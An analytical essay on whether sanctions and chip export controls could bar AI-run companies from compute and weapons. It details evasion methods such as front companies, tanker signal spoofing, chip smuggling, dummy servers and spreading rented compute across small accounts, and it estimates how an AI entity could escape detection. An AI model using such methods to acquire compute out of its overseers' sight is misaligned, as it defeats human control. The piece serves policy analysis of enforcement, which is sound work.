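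Banning AI-run companies would be difficult because a company can register in one country, trade in almost any other and remain subject to the company law of the first. Governments earn fees from registrations, so they compete to offer rules that founders like. More than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from this business in the mid-2000s. If one government banned AI-run companies, another could register them. Argentina's bill for automated companies suggests that some governments might welcome them.

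Existing companies could also change their legal home without moving their servers. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies both enter and leave by at least one method, such as a merger or a sale of all their assets. The other two, China and Japan, allowed neither.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to sanctions, because they don't depend on where a company is registered. The Seychelles could register ten thousand AI persons, but it has no factory that makes advanced chips. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize a foreign company's local assets and set conditions for doing business on its territory, but observes that governments generally defer to the company law of the place of registration. Sanctions officials, however, routinely restrict foreign companies that are legal at home, so an AI person might survive by changing its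 registration and still be unable to buy chips.

LoPucki also worries about detection, which sanctions do not solve. In an experiment that LoPucki describes, the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company, and 17 were willing to do so without independent proof of identity. LoPucki cited an estimate that an American bill requiring companies to disclose their real owners had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed a version in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. A chip seller in Singapore therefore cannot count on the American government to know who really owns an American company, let alone whether an AI runs it.

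Governments might also compete to host AI persons' data centres. This would be harder than selling registrations, because a data centre needs land, electricity and a continuing supply of chips, and is difficult to hide. A host country that ignored the ban could lose its chip supply.

### Which countries would have to join?

For new advanced chips, the essential group is small:

- The United States is home to the leading AI chip designers and much of the design software and manufacturing equipment.
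- Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips.
- South Korea makes most of the high-speed memory they need.
- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines used to print the finest chip patterns.
- Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials.

American product rules could bind many of these companies even if their governments objected, but enforcement would be easier with local help. Some of these governments already have suitable laws. Taiwan, for example, added 18 products, including chip-making equipment, to its own export control list in February 2026.

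China would be the most important country outside the group. It makes its own AI chips, and although they are less advanced than the best foreign ones, an AI person could partly compensate by buying more. China bought Iranian oil because it was cheap, but it might cooperate on chips, because its own companies are short of advanced ones and its government might be as reluctant as any other to let AIs accumulate compute. Countries with large data centres would also have to join, because an AI person that cannot buy chips could rent them.

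A weapons ban would need many more members, since dozens of countries make small arms and drones. A 2017 American law threatens sanctions on anyone who makes a significant deal with Russia's arms industry. Turkey and India both bought Russia's S-400 air defence system despite the threat. The United States sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency in 2020, but Turkey kept the missiles. The United States has not sanctioned India for its purchase.

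### Why chip makers give more leverage than the dollar

Arms dealers use dollars for convenience and can accept yuan, gold or oil instead, but buyers of advanced chips have no comparable substitute for them. A payment ban also fails if even one bank will handle the money.

Suppose 200 banks could handle an AI person's payment and each independently has a 99 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is about 13 percent. With three chip suppliers and the same odds for each, it is about 97 percent. Real firms don't decide independently, and one of three suppliers can keep selling for a year, as Seagate did. But officials can watch three suppliers much more closely than 200 banks.

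This advantage is greatest at the factory. After the first sale, thousands of distributors, data centres and second-hand dealers may own chips that remain useful for years. American law still applies to many resales, but officials face much the same problem as they do with banks, because a barred buyer needs only one willing seller.

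## How do blocked parties keep trading?

Blocked parties usually keep trading by paying someone to hide who they are or where their goods come from. They buy through front companies, which trade in their own names for a hidden customer. They sell oil using old tankers, whose crews conceal the ships' positions and transfer cargo at sea. Both methods survive, even though official advisories describe them in detail, because enough people profit from them in places where the authorities do not look closely. An AI person that wanted compute or weapons would find some of the same conditions, although chips are harder to disguise than oil.

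### A purchase through two companies

Suppose a blocked factory wants a machine tool. If it orders directly, the maker's screening software finds its name on a sanctions list and the maker refuses. The factory instead asks a trading firm to buy the machine. The firm is a few months old and its owner has no public connection to the factory, so screening finds nothing. The factory pays a fee and has to trust the firm's owner with its money, since it can hardly sue over a deal that both sides meant to conceal.

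The maker might still refuse to ship to the trading firm's country. The trading firm can then order through a reseller in a third country. The reseller buys the machine as if for its own market and sends it on, which hides the destination but adds a second journey, a second set of customs papers and a second markup. If the reseller adds 10 percent and the trading firm 15 percent, the factory pays $126,500 before freight. The factory probably also gives up warranty repairs, because a technician's visit would reveal where the machine was. Payment goes back through the same chain, so the maker's bank sees only a payment from an ordinary reseller.

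Some simpler schemes misstate where goods are going. The Institute for Financial Integrity describes a case in which German prosecutors allege that a state legislator exported a vehicle crane to Belarus and declared Kazakhstan as its destination. Much larger schemes use procurement networks, such as those in Iran, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates that the US Treasury sanctioned in February 2026 for supplying Iran's missile and drone programmes.

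Front companies are cheap to replace, but those set up cheaply tend to look alike. According to OFAC's *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders* (2025), the companies that own tankers for Iranian networks often have similar names and use their ship manager's address. Their owners may have no public profile or visible source of wealth. A seller checking one such company might notice nothing odd, but an investigator comparing fifty would see the pattern.

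### How an oil cargo loses its past

An oil exporter under sanctions has to hide the seller rather than the buyer. Iran ships about 90 percent of its seaborne crude exports from Kharg Island. Tankers broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A tanker bound for Kharg may switch off its AIS transmitter or broadcast the identity number of another ship, sometimes one that has already been scrapped.

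Insurers and ports treat long gaps in a ship's position signal as a warning sign. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) gives this as the reason some tankers broadcast false positions instead of switching the signal off. People at the port can see the ship, so the false signal deceives only those who follow it from a distance. The study identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably done this, which establishes that the practice exists, but the range is too wide to show how common it is.

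The tanker then meets a second one, often off Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, and pumps the oil across. Such ship-to-ship transfers are lawful and often have ordinary commercial reasons. But OFAC reports that an Iranian shipment usually involves three to five of them, which makes little commercial sense. After these transfers, the ship that delivers the oil to China can be one that has never been near Iran.

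The papers have to match the cargo's claimed origin, so someone alters the certificate of origin or obtains a new one from officials in a country with lax customs procedures. The ship's operators may also disguise its registration. Every merchant ship is supposed to sail under the flag of the country that registers it. Some of these tankers move from one lax registry to another, while others claim a flag they have no right to fly. OFAC suggests asking for more documents if a ship has changed flags three times in a year.

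A laboratory can sometimes still identify the oil, because crude from Iranian fields has a distinctive chemical signature. Blending it with other crude makes the signature harder to detect. A more basic problem is that a refinery that got a discount because the oil was Iranian has no reason to order the test.

### North Korea's petroleum cap

The UN Security Council allows North Korea to import 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year, a limit it set in 2017. The UN Panel of Experts that monitored the sanctions found that North Korea had exceeded the limit every year from 2018. The panel also warned that North Korea was refitting ordinary cargo ships to carry fuel.

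Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate ended the next month. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), accuses Russia of closing the panel to avoid scrutiny of its own arms trade with North Korea. The team had published two reports by August 2026. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body appointed by the Council.

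For 2024, governments reported deliveries equal to about 60 percent of the cap, or roughly 300,000 barrels. The BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024) describes 43 visits by North Korean tankers to one terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October. Pictures taken at sea appear to show the tankers arriving empty and leaving almost full. Using satellite images, the BBC and the Open Source Centre, a research group, calculated that the tankers had carried more than a million barrels.

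These tankers made little effort to hide. IStories' *Leaked Russian Records Reveal Obscure Firms Helping Bust North Korean Oil Sanctions* (2025) reports that one of them, the Paek Yang San 1, flew the North Korean flag when it docked. Concealment is expensive, and North Korea needed less of it once Russia was willing to load its ships.

Imports probably grew in 2025. South Korea's intelligence service put them at over 3.5 million barrels, more than seven times the cap, according to a lawmaker quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea continues UN sanction violation* (2026). This second-hand figure is weaker evidence than the satellite images. The lawmaker added that North Korea had sold about 1.5 million tons of coal, which it is banned from exporting, and had begun labelling some of it as Russian.

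### How much oil do dark ships carry?

The most ambitious estimate comes from *Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of "dark" tankers, which switch off their AIS transmitters to evade detection. There is no reliable list of such ships to train a detection program on, so the researchers looked for suspicious behaviour in more than 330 million AIS records from 2017 to 2023.

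They gave each voyage a score. A voyage counted as suspicious if it began or ended at a port in a sanctioned country after the sanctions took effect. It could also score points if the ship's transmitter was silent for unusually long near such a port, if its silence overlapped with that of a nearby tanker, or if the ship made odd detours or changed speed oddly. They combined each ship's average score with its age, its flag, the size of its operator's fleet and the time it spent idle. For each year, an algorithm then sorted the ships into dark and ordinary groups. Satellite images supported some of the results. One shows the tanker Roma loading at Kharg Island in August 2022 with its transmitter off.

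On average, the dark group contained 555 tankers, about a quarter of the world's crude tankers, and carried 9.3 million metric tons of sanctioned crude a month, or around 2.2 million barrels a day. This was 7 percent of all crude exports recorded in a UN trade database. It was probably less than 10 percent of seaborne exports, since Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues say that more than three-quarters of the crude trade goes by sea. They describe the dark group's share as nearly half of global seaborne crude exports, but they compare it only with the exports that the database records as seaborne.

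The tonnage is uncertain too. The researchers assume that every dark ship sails full, and they include voyages from sanctioned ports during which these ships kept broadcasting. But they leave out tankers that carry refined products and about 700 crude tankers a year that broadcast nothing, some of which were out of service. A February 2025 draft had put the total at 7.8 million tons a month. The researchers also trace only about 15 percent of the oil to China, although China bought most of Iran's exports. They follow ships, so they can lose track of oil that changes ships on the way.

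Radar offers an independent check because it can detect a ship whether or not it is broadcasting. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compared satellite radar with AIS records at Russian ports. At the western ports, activity on radar roughly doubled relative to the tonnage in the AIS record, and the gap was largest after the European embargo of December 2022. The gap grew because broadcasts declined, not because radar detected more ships. This fits the account that tankers stopped broadcasting, though the study does not estimate how much oil they carried.

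### Counting and listing the shadow fleet

The shadow fleet is a loose group of tankers that specialise in sanctioned oil. Most are old, their owners are obscure, and their insurance is often doubtful. The group overlaps with the dark fleet but is not the same, because some of its ships broadcast their positions normally. S&P Global (2025) counted 940 such tankers in May 2025, about 17 percent of all tankers above a certain size. *Shadow fleet expands to maintain sanctioned oil flows* (Lin, 2025) gives a count of 978 by September, with 18.5 percent of the world's tanker capacity. KSE Institute's *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) counted 862 in June 2026, but included only ships that had carried Russian oil since the start of 2023, so the lower number doesn't mean the fleet had shrunk.

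Western governments have responded mainly by listing individual ships. The European Union had listed nearly 600 by early 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. Of the 862 ships in KSE Institute's count, 68 percent were on at least one Western list, but the United States had listed only 227. A few ships carried a large share of the oil, so which ships governments list matters as well as how many.

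A listing can bar a ship from ports, insurance and other services. In January 2025 the United States listed more than 180 vessels at once, most of them tankers in the Russian trade. Many stood idle for a time, and some later returned to work. Listing also has the perverse effect of encouraging owners to stay in the sanctioned trade. S&P Global reported in January 2026 that it is extremely difficult for tankers in the shadow fleet to return to regular trade. The owner of a listed tanker can scrap it or keep carrying sanctioned oil, and carrying oil pays better as long as somebody will load the ship.

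Boarding ships has had a more visible effect. A ship that flies a false flag has no country to protect it, so a foreign navy may be able to stop it lawfully. Sea and Job's *A Structural Shift in Russia's Shadow Fleet* reports that the United States, Britain and France began boarding, seizing or detaining such tankers in December 2025. Nine interdictions followed in just over eight weeks. In that period 40 tankers switched to the Russian flag, and the maritime data company Windward expected at least 120 more to follow. The tankers that switched are easier to identify, but they now have Russia's protection, so stopping one means a confrontation with Russia.

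### What makes evasion pay

Blocked parties first need people willing to help them. Schuler's (2025) *U.S. Sanctions UAE Oil Shipping Network, Tankers, and China Terminal* reports that in April 2025 the United States sanctioned Jugwinder Singh Brar, a shipping magnate in the United Arab Emirates with a fleet of nearly 30 vessels, for allegedly smuggling Iranian petroleum. Helpers need not share their customers' politics. Freight News' *Shadow tanker fleet expands* cites an investigation that found Western shipowners had earned more than $6 billion by selling old tankers into the shadow fleet, at prices far above scrap value.

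Helpers can also serve several blocked parties. In August 2025, S&P Global counted 193 tankers that had carried oil from more than one of Russia, Iran and Venezuela, up from 35 at the end of 2024. An AI person might therefore be able to use an existing smuggling network instead of building its own.

Evasion also requires blocked buyers to pay enough above the market price to cover the intermediary's risk. Suppose an intermediary buys $1 million of banned goods for a customer and has a one in ten chance of being caught, in which case it loses the goods and pays a fine of twice their value. It needs a markup of about 33 percent to break even. If it operates where no one will collect the fine, it risks only the goods and needs a markup of about 11 percent. A government that doesn't look for evasion or doesn't punish it therefore makes evasion cheaper for everyone who can reach its territory.

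Sellers of sanctioned oil have to offer a discount, because refineries can buy lawful crude elsewhere. Iran's discount in 2023 was at least $13 a barrel, which would save a refinery at least $26 million on a supertanker carrying two million barrels. The discount can shrink as more ships join the trade, and Lin reports that the shadow fleet has helped to reduce it. Fernández-Villaverde's *The Dark Side of Shipping* describes dark shipping as "a market response to binding constraints" rather than a marginal loophole.

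An AI person would be the buyer in this bargain. A ban would leave it no lawful source of large amounts of compute, so it might pay far more than the market price. An AI that resold its computing work would stop buying when the premium exceeded its profit, but one that wanted compute for its own purposes could keep paying until its money ran out.

### Chips, computing time and weapons

Oil is well suited to sanctions evasion because barrels are interchangeable and can't be individually numbered. Advanced chips have serial numbers, so a manufacturer can record which customer received each one, and an inspector can later check whether the customer still has it. Investigators also have much longer to find a chip, because it stays useful for years, while oil is usually gone within months of delivery.

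Tankers have permanent identity numbers, but sanctions evaders broadcast the numbers of scrapped ships instead, because most observers see only the signal. A registry of chip serial numbers would have the same weakness if regulators relied on photographs and spreadsheets from the owner. Even an honest inspection would show where a chip was but not whose work it was running.

Chips are also much easier to move than oil. At $70 a barrel, a supertanker's cargo is worth $140 million. At $30,000 a chip, the same money would buy about 4,700 chips. Installed in eight-chip servers weighing roughly 130 kilograms each, they would weigh about 76 tons, which one large cargo aircraft could carry. Satellites can photograph two tankers side by side at sea but can't pick out a pallet of servers in an airport warehouse. The smuggling cases suggest that smugglers can often move chips by ordinary freight.

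Rented computing time resembles oil more closely. Suppose a reseller rents 1,000 chips from a data centre and serves 200 customers. If a hidden AI person uses 50 of the chips, the data centre's operator sees only one client with an ordinary contract. The reseller has mixed forbidden work with lawful work, and customs officers have no cargo to inspect. A second reseller in another country would make the buyer even harder to find.

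A data centre sells computing time by the hour, so it can cut off a customer as soon as it learns that the customer is a barred AI person. If investigators have a 10 percent chance of discovering the AI person in any month, it has a 28 percent chance of staying hidden for a year. It could reduce the risk by spreading its work across many small accounts. That would be practical for running copies of a finished model, but much less so for training a large one, which usually requires many chips with fast connections between them.

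Weapons can be identified by their parts and markings even after they explode, but this did not stop an arms trade that both North Korea and Russia wanted. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the British organisation Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024, and identified it as North Korean partly from the bolts around the igniter and the Korean characters on some parts. The team also cites one government's estimate that Russian ships carried up to nine million rounds of ammunition out of North Korea in 49 shipments during 2024. The Open Source Centre's estimate is lower, at 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025.

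Private buyers have a harder time. The Institute for Financial Integrity reports that an American court imprisoned two men who had tried to send nearly $4 million of weapons to South Sudan. A British company director was sentenced to more than two years for trying to ship military rifle sights to Hong Kong as low-value cameras. These cases show only failed attempts, and investigators found evidence that the director had made ten earlier shipments. Still, an AI person without a government behind it would be closer to these buyers than to Russia. An arms dealer has to expect questions about who will use the goods, while a company that rents out servers by the hour may never have asked its customers who will use them.

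## How well have listings kept buyers away from advanced chips?

American controls on chip sales to China are the closest test of keeping a class of buyers away from compute. They have probably made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but smuggled chips may still have supplied about a third of the country's AI compute by the end of 2025. Most of the restrictions apply to China as a whole, and the Entity List supplements them. A buyer that wanted a few hundred chips, rather than hundreds of thousands, could usually find a seller.

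### The list and the country rules

The Commerce Department usually refuses to license sales of controlled goods to companies on the Entity List. It listed Huawei in 2019, but unlisted Chinese companies could still buy the best American AI chips. In October 2022, BIS, the department's export control bureau, began requiring a licence for any sufficiently powerful chip going to China, whoever the buyer was. The same rule tightened restrictions on some companies already listed. A year later, BIS tightened the performance limits and extended the licence requirement to companies abroad with parent companies headquartered in China.

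Country rules now account for most of the restrictions on advanced chips, and the list covers buyers those rules miss. For example, a listing can stop a trading firm in Singapore that forwards chips to China, but officials have to find the firm first. The policy researcher Gregory Allen testified to Congress that large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024. In late November 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended listings to subsidiaries.

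Licence rules leave officials free to change their minds. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, made a weaker one called the H20 to stay within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department restricted it in April 2025. The department relented that July. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the department reviews applications. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the department was allowing the more powerful H200 into China case by case. A licensing system for AI persons could loosen in the same way.

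Controls are easiest to enforce at the few firms that design and make advanced chips, but even there some chips seem to have got through. By mid-2025 American officials were investigating TSMC over chips it had made for Huawei. Most known smuggling begins later in the supply chain, where companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers and sell them to distributors and cloud companies around the world.

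### How many chips got through?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be 10 percent of the computing capacity for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

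The researchers reached these figures by simulating 2024 many times, varying their guesses about unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, a real cloud company buys in bulk from the makers and sends part of the order on to China. The researchers based their guesses on press reports, such as one that a smuggler had handled 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips for $120 million.

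As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, so the listings suggest a busy market but don't provide a reliable count.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate through 2025. Epoch, a research group, measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's processing power counts as two. To estimate the total from exports, it added up allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that figure down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. To estimate the total from sales inside China, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each one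 handled, which gave about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The table compares Epoch's medians with earlier ones. The earlier estimate for 2024 is from CNAS, and the one for 2025 is from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
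| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in a year while their computing power tripled, because smugglers moved to newer models.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch based much of its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's. The largest unknown is what share of smuggling has come to light. Epoch's best guess is 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If 100,000 smuggled chips were known, the total would be 125,000 at 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

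Two cases, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Epoch treated them as separate, but prosecutors have since linked them, so the list may count some chips twice.

Epoch's figures imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling would then have supplied about a third of China's total at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

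The same 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, and China's total share, including smuggled chips, would be around 9 percent. That seems low for the world's second-largest economy, which suggests that the controls have had some effect. The controls do not fully explain the low share, because China itself restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again.

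### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people over sales by the server maker Supermicro. The three are accused of helping to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*).

The buyer on paper was a firm the indictment calls Company-1. Prosecutors say it could not have stored or used so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They say $510 million worth arrived there during one stretch in April and May 2025.

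The defendants allegedly deceived an American inspector with dummy servers, replicas of machines that had already left for China. Allen's testimony cites an earlier report of a similar trick. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that smugglers were copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the case. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), his companies allegedly placed orders to hide the real customers, including Megaspeed and buyers in China with military ties. The businessman and another defendant are at large, and a third is awaiting trial. No court has yet tested the allegations, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

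BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors announced the first charges. It is not clear from the public record what first made officials suspicious, but the mismatch between Company-1's purchases and its capacity was an obvious warning sign. A similar comparison raised questions about Megaspeed. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000.

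This kind of check works even if investigators don't know who is behind a buyer, so it could help with AI persons. But it detects only missing chips and can't show whose work is running on the rest.

### A smaller case in Florida

In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with exporting chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa that did no real estate business. It said they had sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped a further shipment of ten supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s. They also identified nearly $3.9 million in payments from China.

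Investigators disrupted the scheme, but the buyers kept the chips that had already arrived. Epoch AI rates the 400 chips as equal to 126 H100s, which adds little to China's total. For an AI person that wanted a few hundred chips, the first two shipments might have been enough.

Other prosecutions fall between these extremes. The parties to a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global accepted that 1,776 H100s had probably reached China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the October 2026 arrest of a California company owner. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork across four federal cases.

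Export enforcement has had modest resources. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported deals, while BIS spent around $55 million a year on enforcement. CNAS recommended a larger budget and rewards for whistleblowers. Rewards might work well against large smuggling schemes, which need many people to keep quiet.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

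Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one in Malaysia, because BIS did not treat renting out computing time as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an opinion BIS issued in 2009 and confirmed in 2014. Even a company on the Entity List could often use chips abroad that it could not receive at home. Epoch's smuggling estimates leave out rented compute because most of it was legal.

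Blocking never had this gap, because it forbids services as well as goods. BIS narrowed the gap in export law with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026). It still regulates the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parents are based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

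According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres that pool their resources count as one. A data centre that buys chips for permitted customers and later switches them to restricted ones may need a licence for the change.

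Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the commerce secretary as seeing a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries.

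It is too early to tell how well the rule will work. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold. The rule also formally removed an unenforced category of export controls on AI model weights, so it is stricter about hardware than about models.

More than four years passed between the first China-wide chip controls and this rule. A ban on AI persons that covered only chip sales would probably leave the same gap for rented compute, and the gap would matter more. A Chinese company may want chips at home, where no foreign government can switch them off, but an AI person can work equally well from a server in any country. Lawmakers would need to cover rented compute from the beginning, as blocking sanctions do.

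Rules barring AI persons from compute would also need a lower threshold. A limit of 760 H100s makes sense for a country that wants hundreds of thousands, but it would let an AI person rent several hundred without anyone needing a licence.

### Checking where the chips are

Timing a chip's reply to a signal can show roughly where the chip is. A server at a known location sends it a coded message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The actual limit is shorter, because signals travel more slowly through cables. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may have delayed it.

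CNAS proposed that foreign owners of controlled chips use such checks to prove that the chips are not in China. No American law requires this yet. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

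According to the March 2026 committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the act would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of detecting diverted chips. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case makes this a serious objection.

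The chip industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 its trade association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet them. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

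Location checks would help less with AI persons than with China. A chip in Shanghai is suspicious because of where it is, but an AI person's chips could be anywhere. The checks could still reveal that chips had left a licensed data centre, which would make it harder to build a hidden data centre.

### Checking who is using them

To bar AI persons from compute, officials would need to know who was using the chips. Banks have long had to identify their customers, but compute providers in the United States have had no equivalent general duty. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

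The November rule comes closer, but only for the chips and data centres it covers. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. This goes beyond the 50 Percent Rule, which ignores control. But the checks are meant to find out where a company is based and who is behind it. A company in Texas with a Texan owner would pass, even if an AI made all its decisions.

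A rule for AI persons could use the same structure with different questions. A provider might ask any customer above a certain size whether an AI can place orders or choose what the chips are used for, and require a named human to sign the answer. Some customers would lie, but prosecutors could then charge the human who signed the false statement without proving that the AI controlled the company.

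### What this suggests for AI persons

About 3 percent of the world's compute, or 660,000 H100-equivalents, got through to China despite the chip controls. A ban on AI persons that leaked as much would still keep them away from most compute. But the leaked chips would be enough to give 2,200 AI persons 300 H100s each, so the leak could defeat a ban meant to stop any single AI person from getting a few hundred chips.

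Smuggling markups would reduce the number of chips a rich buyer could get but would not stop the purchase. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so an AI person with $10 million would get chips originally worth between $5 million and $6.7 million. Some smuggled chips sell for less. In one deal that Epoch lists, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent.

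Nobody seems to have measured how long the controls delay buyers, but the delay may be short for small orders. Prosecutors say B200s were on their way to China in April 2025, only months after Nvidia began shipping them in large numbers. Chinese sellers have told reporters that customers order 200 or 300 chips at a time. An AI person that could reach the same sellers might wait weeks or months rather than years.

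A small buyer is also harder to catch. Suppose smugglers send 100 chips at a time and investigators stop one shipment in five. A buyer that wants 300 chips needs about four shipments and has a 41 percent chance of losing none of them. A buyer that wants 300,000 needs about 3,750 shipments and loses 750, each of which gives investigators new leads. Large orders also attract attention. Nvidia carried out an inspection because of the size of a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company.

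AI persons might find smuggling harder than Chinese buyers do, mainly because reselling controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers there can advertise online and deliver in bulk. If most countries, including China, banned sales to AI persons, sellers would have to hide the final sale as well as the smuggling that precedes it. But even one large country that stayed out of the ban could provide the same kind of open market.

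A ban might also work better if it left AI persons a lawful way to buy some compute. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of other AI chips into the country in about three months, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch cites. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction. Similarly, an AI person that could lawfully rent 50 chips would have less reason to get them from a smuggler, and any AI persons that still used smugglers would be more likely to want enough chips to be worth investigating.

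Three hundred H100s could run many copies of a finished model but would be far too few to train one of the largest. The chip controls are therefore more likely to stop an AI person from acquiring as much compute as a major laboratory than to keep it from getting any. Whether that is enough depends on how much an AI could do with a few hundred chips, which probably grows as software becomes more efficient.

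## How well have sanctions kept components out of weapons?

Sanctions have made foreign components more expensive for Russian arms makers, and briefly scarcer for a few months in 2022, but have not cut off the supply. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a drone that came down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. Finished weapons are easier to control because they have few makers, who already need government permission to sell them. A ban on AI persons buying arms would therefore probably work much better for missiles than for drone parts.

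### From wreckage to customs records

When a missile or drone comes down in Ukraine, technicians take the wreckage apart and read the markings on the chips. A marking often includes the maker's logo, a part number and a code for the date of manufacture. Ukrainian military intelligence publishes the results in a database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,107 components from 208 weapons at the end of September 2026. The marking on one Analog Devices chip from an RM-48U missile includes the digits 225, and the database dates the chip to the 25th week of 2022. That was four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the chip can't have come from a pre-war stockpile.

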